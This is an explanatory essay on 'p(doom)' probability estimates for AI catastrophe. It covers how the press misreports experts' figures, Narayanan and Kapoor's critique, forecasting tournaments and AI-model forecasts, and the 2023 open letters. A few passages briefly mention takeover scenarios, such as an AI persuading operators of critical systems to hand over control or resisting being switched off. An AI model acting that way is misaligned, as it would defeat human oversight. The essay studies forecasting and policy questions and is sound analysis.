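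Amodei's figure has stayed about the same, but its meaning has changed. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Logan Bartlett that there was a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through misuse by people and conflict between nations. Four months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described the figure as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". In June 2025 eWeek credited it to an interview with a different podcaster, Shapira. When Amodei used the phrase "really, really badly" that September, Axios explained that VandeHei had asked about things going wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity".

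Other outlets interpreted the phrase differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to cover threats to "societal systems" and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. Windows Central put job losses and security risks in its headline, then wrote in the article about a 25 per cent chance of AI "dooming us all". Axios also wrote that Amodei had given the 25 per cent figure before, but in 2023 it was the top of a range of 10 to 25 per cent. He may have become more worried by 2025, or may just have preferred to give a single number.

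Wikipedia's table lists "10–90%" for Holden Karnofsky, formerly head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but he didn't offer that range as his p(doom). He was writing about a hypothetical in which companies build transformative AI very soon, and he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that situation below 10 or above 90 per cent. He was criticising other people's overconfidence, though it's fair to infer that his own number was somewhere in between.

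Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at about 5 to 50 per cent, dated May 2025. The figure comes from a written interview on LessWrong in May 2011, and the later date is probably when an editor looked it up. A reader who sorts the table by date would take it for a leading AI scientist's view after ChatGPT, but Legg gave it more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. The interviewer had asked about the consequences of badly done AI. Legg chose to answer for human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, so his figure assumed that such AI exists. He wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

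Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two estimates of p(doom). His own impression is that the risk is above 50 per cent, but he lowers this to 10 to 20 per cent after taking account of what other experts think. Most reporters use the lower figure, which is his best overall judgement. The higher figure is better for averaging the opinions of many experts, because the lower one already reflects his colleagues' views and using it would count those views twice.

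Leaving out a condition can also make AI sound less dangerous. eWeek's article reports that 76 per cent of researchers in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence see AGI as an unrealistic goal. The question was whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 per cent thought that unlikely or very unlikely. Many people who hold that view expect AGI to arrive some other way.

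Lack of space explains part of this, since a headline has room for a number but not for a definition. Reporters may also worry, probably more than they need to, that a range makes the speaker look unsure. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw a number alone and others saw it with its uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced trust more. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, which have a true value, so the result may not fully apply to p(doom).

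### Two people who both say 10 per cent

Even a perfectly reported p(doom) can conceal most of what someone thinks. For a catastrophe that only AGI can cause, the estimate is a product of two others:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom given AGI)

Suppose Ada thinks AGI is unlikely this century but would almost certainly be disastrous, while Ben thinks it will probably arrive and probably turn out fine.

| | Ada | Ben |
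|---|---|---|
| P(AGI this century) | 12.5% | 80% |
| P(doom given AGI) | 80% | 12.5% |
| P(doom) | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) if both come to think AGI is 95% likely | 76% | about 12% |

Ada and Ben would have the same p(doom) in a table of estimates, but they disagree about whether the technology will work and what happens if it does, and they'd probably want different laws. Ada might support a permanent ban on AGI, since she thinks it would be lethal and doesn't expect to lose much by banning it. Ben thinks AGI would have a 12.5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, so a ban might deprive humanity of a great deal. He'd rather spend money on reducing the risk.

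They would also react differently to the same news. If a laboratory announced a breakthrough that convinced both of them that AGI was nearly certain, Ada's estimate would rise to 76 per cent and Ben's would barely move. A reporter who asked for their numbers again might write that experts had split, although they had disagreed from the start.

People who expect the same outcome from AI can also give very different probabilities, because they define doom differently. Two researchers might both expect AI to take control of the world and leave humans alive. If only one of them counts loss of control as doom, that one might say 90 per cent and the other 5, and a reporter could mistake the difference in definitions for a bitter disagreement about what will happen.

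Bengio's 20 per cent, from the ABC News feature, splits in the same way, into 50 per cent for P(AGI) and 40 per cent for P(doom given AGI). The 40 per cent figure follows if AI or its users would be about 80 per cent likely to attack humanity, and humanity would have an even chance of fending them off. Bengio said only that an attack was more than 50 per cent likely, so his inputs allow any total between 12.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 25 per cent (0.5 × 1 × 0.5).

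ABC News published Bengio's inputs along with his total of 20 per cent, so readers could see what would change his estimate and where they disagreed with him. If human-level AI became 90 per cent likely and nothing else changed, his p(doom) would rise to 36 per cent (0.9 × 0.4). If instead researchers found defences that raised the chance of fending off an attack from 50 to 75 per cent, it would fall to 10 per cent. Someone who took human-level AI for granted and gave it a one-in-five chance of going wrong would also say 20 per cent, but would think such a machine half as likely to cause a catastrophe as Bengio does.

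### Whether to keep asking

In January 2024, Isaac King argued on LessWrong for dropping the term. He starts from this ambiguity, but his argument is mainly about persuasion. Most people find explicit probabilities strange outside of betting and weather forecasts, and they also find AI extinction strange. King thinks that presenting both at once leads people to reject both, and lets opponents easily reply that somebody made the number up. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* is a good example of this reaction. It introduces p(doom) as a "pseudo-scientific" way for people to say how strongly they believe something.

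King points out that campaigners persuaded the public to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously without building their case on subjective probabilities. He wants people who worry about AI to speak plainly, and suggests they say that we are "gambling with our lives" on an unproven technology. Jacob Coxon used the same four words in his resignation post, which drew over 110 million views. That reach seems to support King's advice, but according to Axios, the story became far more explosive once Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and put a number on the risk. Both posts came from insiders, so it's hard to say how much the number added.

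Plain words can also be misread. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its verbal terms numerically, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms in 24 countries and found that people interpreted them as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Readers did better when the sentence also included the number. Perhaps King would accept using words and numbers together, since he does not object to probabilities among people who understand them and have agreed on the event.

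His other complaint is that p(doom) has become a sign of group membership. People who worry about AI take a high number as a sign that someone is serious about the subject, while outsiders use it to dismiss that person as a doomer. Roose's article also treated the number partly as a way for people to show that they had thought about the risks. If that's right, people have a reason to shade their answers towards what their friends say, and a list of p(doom)s partly reflects who their friends are. This is plausible, but I know of no measurement of the size of the effect.

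Some of the people with the most quoted numbers dislike the question as much as King does. Yudkowsky, whose "over 95 per cent" is near the top of most lists, has asked people to stop using p(doom). He would rather ask what minimum policy someone thinks would prevent extinction. That question is more informative, but it is hard to answer on stage and assumes that some policy would be enough.

Yudkowsky's alternative does address another weakness of p(doom), which sounds like a fixed fact about the world even though it depends on what people do. Christiano's 22 per cent estimate for AI takeover accounted for realistic efforts to prevent one. When a reader put the risk at over 95 per cent if governance is absent or ineffective, Christiano replied that he would perhaps say 50 per cent with no policy effort at all. The 28-point difference, which interviewers almost never ask for, is his rough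 guess at how much policy could reduce the risk. It is arguably more useful to a legislator than either estimate.

Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, doubts that the numbers lead to serious discussion. In a September 2026 column, he wrote that people make predictions for many reasons besides being right, including small talk, attention and reputation. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made experts more accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction that way, because no one would be left to score it if it came true.

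Harford prefers forecasts of smaller disasters. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chances of AI causing disasters that range from a thousand deaths, or a billion pounds in losses, to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe and check the smaller events, which may provide evidence about the larger ones. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

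Even an accurate number might not help anyone decide what to do. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. He suspects that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom)s may similarly be a way to avoid talking about how to regulate AI, protect jobs or prevent extinction. He offers this as a question and gives no evidence that people who exchange numbers then talk less about policy.

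Shapira thinks asking for a number makes the discussion more productive. He accepts that arguing over 30 or 70 per cent would be a waste of time. But by his count, more than a third of his guests either give a figure far outside the range of 10 to 90 per cent or object to giving a probability at all. He finds that their views on policy often follow from this. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, said over 90 per cent, and the policy writer Dean Ball said under 0.1 per cent. Shapira thought the rest of their disagreement made much more sense after that. The influence may partly run the other way, with people who dislike regulation settling on a low number. Even then, an audience could learn from the answers how far apart Tegmark and Ball were.

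Giving a number also makes clear that many people who worry about AI extinction think the chance is 10 per cent or more. Critics have often assumed that these people worry only because the stakes are so enormous that even a one-in-a-billion chance would matter, and saying "I'm worried about AI" doesn't correct that assumption. Vague language can mislead reporters badly. In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a 2021 paper by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter recalls that the wording of a 2019 essay by Christiano led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was fairly low. Journalists misread Christiano again four years later, when he used numbers.

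Shapira's defence works best for his own format, where guests often spend more than an hour explaining what they meant by the number. Readers of a headline see the number without that explanation.

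## Whether the number can be justified: Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a good reason for giving a p(doom) of 30 per cent rather than 3. A podcast guest can explain exactly which event the number refers to and still lack such a reason. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor was his doctoral student when they wrote the essay. They reposted it in autumn 2026, saying that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

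Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts, but they don't mind academics or companies making them. If two strangers announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing the evidence, and the two researchers think a percentage for AI extinction should be treated the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard because of a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because other people can ignore them. But a government that restricts people because of a probability has to explain it to them, and can do so only if the forecaster has explained it first. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on open models,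 which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who lose access to such models could fairly ask where the 10 per cent came from.

The principle is less one-sided than this suggests, because a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to a possible danger on the basis of another controversial belief, that the system will be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Governments do the opposite with new medicines and nuclear reactors, requiring companies to show that these are safe enough before selling or operating them. Which rule suits AI is a political question, and showing that p(doom) is unreliable doesn't settle it.

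### Three ways to justify a probability

Insurers can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because they have records of similar drivers (a reference class). They have to decide which drivers count as similar, but this might change the estimate by only about 20 per cent. The choice of reference class matters more in politics. No country had left the euro before 2015, so Tetlock suggested that someone forecasting a Greek exit could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

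People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Nobody in those examples built a machine more capable than people, or lost control of one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that induction, or estimating from past cases, can't produce a probability for extinction from AI.

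A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists can still estimate the risk. They extrapolate from the energy and frequency of thousands of observed small impacts to estimate the frequency of impacts too large and rare to have been seen. Then they use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

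This works because asteroids and dust are purely physical systems. The risk from AI depends on inventions people haven't made and on what governments do about them. Some researchers estimate when AGI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumption is shaky, and even a correct arrival date wouldn't show whether people will lose control of AGI.

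Others have tried to model the whole path to disaster. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Alex Bates uses a series of conditional probabilities to estimate a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He also warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If a forecaster thinks 0.01 per cent and 10 per cent are equally plausible, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.3 per cent, even though both summarise the same opinion. A model like this lets critics see which assumption they reject, but the assumptions are still guesses.

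That leaves subjective probability, where a forecaster offers a judgement and asks people to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Liron Shapira objected that they had misunderstood the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object that forecasters have very little evidence with which to revise this one, so their estimates end up close to where they started.

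### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to do better was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October 2022. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, describes the hope that specialist knowledge and forecasting skill would together lead to a consensus, but the participants did not reach one in most categories of risk.

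The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from almost zero to 1 per cent. Participants could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor admire the tournament's openness and think its published reasoning supports their case. Some participants imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. These are reasonable speculations, but they aren't special knowledge, and nobody had a quantitative model of what happens after powerful AI arrives.

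The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, had worked as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid policies. It assumes that working harder on a question brings people closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, they may only get better at guessing what the group thinks. Now that the medians are public, participants in a second tournament could also start from them and agree more closely without having learned anything about AI.

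The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 short-range questions, which now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. So the results so far can't show whether the 3 per cent or the 0.38 per cent deserves more trust, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

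Later results have also weakened their essay's advice that anyone who insisted on using these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because experts on a subject tend to forecast worse. In the tournament, experts did no worse overall and did better on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

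This also weakens the essay's claim that p(doom) estimates are probably too high. Narayanan and Kapoor list several possible biases: people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, worried people may be more likely to take up forecasting, and giving a high number can signal commitment to the cause. These are all plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low. One could be that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Faster progress doesn't necessarily make catastrophe more likely, though, because better AI might also help people control it.

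Being right about the technology may not help forecasters much with politics and culture. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier attempt to describe AI's development year by year. Most of its technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. An estimate of p(doom) needs both kinds of prediction, because the risk depends on what governments and companies do with the technology.

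### Why a good record says little about rare events

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose Clara gives a rare disaster a probability of 1 per cent, David gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Clara's score is 0.01² = 0.0001 and David's is practically zero.

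Suppose Clara also gave the winner of an election a 70 per cent chance and David gave the same candidate 60. Clara's penalty is 0.3² = 0.09, and David's is 0.4² = 0.16. Her advantage of 0.07 equals the total penalty for 700 disaster forecasts like the first, so she could exaggerate the probability of all 700 disasters ten-thousandfold and still match David's record.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports those probabilities exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the two forecasters answer separate sets of questions. It would take around a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better Brier score.

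The number is so large because the forecasters differ on only one question in 100, and then only slightly. Averaged over all questions, the better forecaster's advantage is about 0.0000003. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, a million times as much. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it a millionfold takes a million squared, or a trillion, questions. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it takes about a hundred million.

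Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration from a record. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. An examiner who asked only about rare events would need far fewer. For example, someone who gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance should expect about three of them to happen. If the forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 per cent, so seeing none would be good evidence of exaggeration.

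But the 300 disasters would need to resemble AI extinction closely enough for skill at forecasting them to carry over to forecasting it. Nobody has such a set of disasters, so the lack of a reference class is a bigger problem for p(doom) than the arithmetic is.

### Forecasts from a panel and from AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks more precise questions than "what's your p(doom)?" Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its standing panel for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered for two scenarios, one where AI stays a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers.

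In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. It asks four leading AI models about a similar event and takes the median. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short rationale. The exercise runs weekly, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The table combines the panel's medians with the first AIRO results, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

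| Who was asked | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, with no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Each of these questions has an event, a deadline and a stated condition, which removes much of the ambiguity in interview answers. The institute was less careful with Amodei's 25 per cent, which it presents in its launch post as the chance of human extinction.

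Experts who assume rapid progress give a probability five times as high for 2100 as experts who assume slow progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses elections and the economy to explain why this doesn't mean that slowing AI would cut the risk by four-fifths. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the election, so a forecast of hard times "if the opposition wins" doesn't show that its policies would cause them. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also have fiercer competition between countries, which slowing the technology wouldn't remove.

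The AI models' estimate for 2050 is three times the experts', but individual models ranged from 1.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (Harford gave the figure as under 5 per cent, perhaps from a later run.) The institute trusts the models mainly because one of them had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is evidence of skill on questions with known answers, and such evidence has the same limits for a machine as for a person. The models' training data probably also includes many human p(doom) estimates.

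The more original part of AIRO is its forecasts of smaller losses, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

Harford hopes we might learn something about large losses from small ones, which is how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. But it is hard to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose an AI accident that kills at least 100 people happens once a year. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is eight million times larger. If making the death toll ten times larger makes an event ten times rarer, such a catastrophe would happen about once in eight million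 years. If it makes the event only about three times rarer (the square root of ten), the catastrophe would happen about once in 2,800 years.

Researchers might be able to measure that rate for small accidents, but they would have to assume that it stays the same for larger ones. That assumption is fairly safe for asteroids, because large and small ones obey the same physics. But the panel expected the smaller AI disasters to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A long record of power cuts could be excellent evidence about the next one and provide almost no evidence about whether a superintelligent system would let people switch it off.

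### Acting without a reliable number

Governments often prepare for dangers whose probability nobody knows. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 without agreeing on the odds of accidental nuclear war. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes the "pre-mortem", in which researchers imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how. This method doesn't require a probability either. His team studied a hypothetical AI-enabled terrorist attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds.

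The team expects such an attack to involve either an open model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Casper recommends filters and user monitoring for closed models, which people can use only through the developer. These measures are worth having whether p(doom) is 1 or 50 per cent. Open models are harder to safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on them as their example of a sacrifice that needs public justification, so dropping p(doom) wouldn't settle that dispute.

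A common reply to the critique is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one implicitly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay on AI forecasters, points out that people implicitly forecast whenever they make a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. The programme pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1 per cent, because a tenth of 0.1 per cent of $100 trillion is $10 billion. A government that turns it down seems to be assuming that the risk is lower.

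The government might have other reasons for refusing, though. Ministers may doubt that the programme would work, or think the money would save more lives elsewhere. Because their refusal depends on several assumptions, nobody can infer a p(doom) from it. Still, the reply is right that not knowing the probability doesn't justify doing nothing.

The same example shows when the exact number matters. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent would value the programme's benefit at $200 billion, and someone who puts it at 17 per cent would value it at $1.7 trillion, so both should support it. If a pause in AI development reduced the risk by the same tenth but cost $1 trillion, it would break even at a risk of 10 per cent, and only the person who puts the risk at 17 per cent should support it.

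A researcher replying on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter therefore proposes starting with the decision and working out the probability threshold at which it would change. Without a threshold, people fall back on impressions. Lina Khan described her 15 per cent estimate as techno-optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider it about a thousand times too high for that label. Some risk managers do set thresholds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that many frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

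The threshold also depends on how bad one thinks the outcome is. If the government in the example valued avoiding extinction a thousand times more, the pause would break even at 0.01 per cent, and even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent would justify it. If the government counted every person who might ever live, almost any probability above zero would justify the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational. They are right that a probability nobody can justify shouldn't lead to drastic measures this easily.

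In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who is consistently right about AI progress, and can be used alongside scenario planning. That is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support if the questions are clear enough, but it doesn't help much with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses. This goes too far if the survey is meant to find out whether researchers are worried, but it is fair if a minister wants to use the median in a cost-benefit calculation.

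Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice has a weakness, which Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on their essay. They recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether a policy shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A modest policy that does some good when the risk is negligible may be much too weak if the risk is high.

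The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to waiting for firmer evidence. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's later article *AI as Normal Technology*, it rejects the idea that people can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overturn today's assumptions about what AI can't do. If so, governments might have very little time between the first convincing evidence and the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their earlier essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

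A forecast of rapid self-improvement needs justifying as much as a p(doom) does, but people can check it as AI develops, for example by measuring how much of AI research machines do without human help. A government could decide in advance which results would trigger an expensive measure such as a pause. It would still have to defend the trigger in public, and the plan would work only if the warning signs appeared before the catastrophe.

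## The open letters of 2023 and the distraction argument

The two best-known public warnings about AI in 2023 gave no probability of catastrophe. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence warning about extinction. Critics replied that the signatories were distracting the public from people AI was already harming, and in June the editors of the scientific journal Nature agreed with them.

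### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

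Much of the letter had little to do with doom, and the word "extinction" doesn't appear in it. Two of its four opening questions were about nonhuman minds replacing people and losing control of civilisation, but the other two were about propaganda and lost jobs. The signatories wanted watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, independent audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

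Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that a few early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute then began checking new signatures.

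The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was much shorter, at 22 words. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed it when it came out on 30 May. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders.

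The comparison with nuclear war became stronger as people repeated it. The signatories had said that both dangers deserved priority, which someone can believe without thinking them equally likely or equally bad. The exaggeration began with the organisers. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Independent's headline for Cuthbertson's report was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn".

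Other coverage ranged from alarm to suspicion. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Vincent's report for ABC News in Australia, described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the first day whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

The organisers mentioned present harms only in the text surrounding the statement. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, mentioned immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use. In its preamble, the centre acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and explained that a short statement would make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe ones. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. A reporter could print the whole statement without the preamble,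 and readers would see nothing about harm that AI was already doing.

### What the critics said was missing

The pause letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter within days. In a reply on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group Gebru founded, they accused the signatories of addressing none of the harms already under way. They named three: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a say for the people affected, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers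 traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce.

The word "none" was too strong. The signatories had asked about propaganda and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and the four authors themselves endorsed the letter's proposal for watermarks. But the pause letter does not mention the artists or the workers who filter content.

Their other complaint was that writing about "powerful digital minds" may lead readers to blame the machine for what a company chose to build. That would be a problem even if newspapers covered present harms as often as before. The four authors wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. Mitchell told Reuters more bluntly, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us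 don't have."

The May statement provoked similar replies. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why anyone would single out extinction during a pandemic and a war in Ukraine, and pointed out that the signatories hadn't mentioned climate change. It added that executives who had signed should shut down their data centres if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. An essay in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. Another, from the Oxford Internet Institute, stressed the energy and water that data centres use.

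Nature's editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other to build it. They said the idea also benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. One neglected danger, they thought, was the race to build AI weapons, which could itself lead to a catastrophic war. They also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion while other communities had no part in it.

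### What newspapers covered

The largest study cited here suggests that extinction did not take over AI news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), then under review, draws on English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, summarised each effect and assigned it to a category.

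| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to self-esteem |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images made without consent |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

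The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can mention several risks. Societal risks appeared seven times as often as existential ones. The Oxford essay's complaint about the environment fits these figures best, since environmental risk was the only one of the six kinds that newspapers mentioned less often than existential risk.

The figures also put a rough limit on crowding out. If every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about present harms, the loss would be about 1,180 articles, or one in 14 of the sample. The effect could be larger if those 1,180 were mostly on front pages, because the study counts a lead story and a passing remark the same way.

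The data also has gaps. Because of paywalls and dead links, the team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it tried to collect. GPT-4o was also poor at recognising some risks, so the team dropped six of its twelve categories. One of these covered structures of power, including the concentration of power that the "Stochastic Parrots" statement criticised.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a 2025 conference paper by Allaham and colleagues, covers six countries over the same period. Its largest category combines socioeconomic and environmental risks, so it doesn't show how little coverage the environment gets on its own. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. The paper doesn't independently confirm the larger study, because the team gathered articles for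 both in much the same way.

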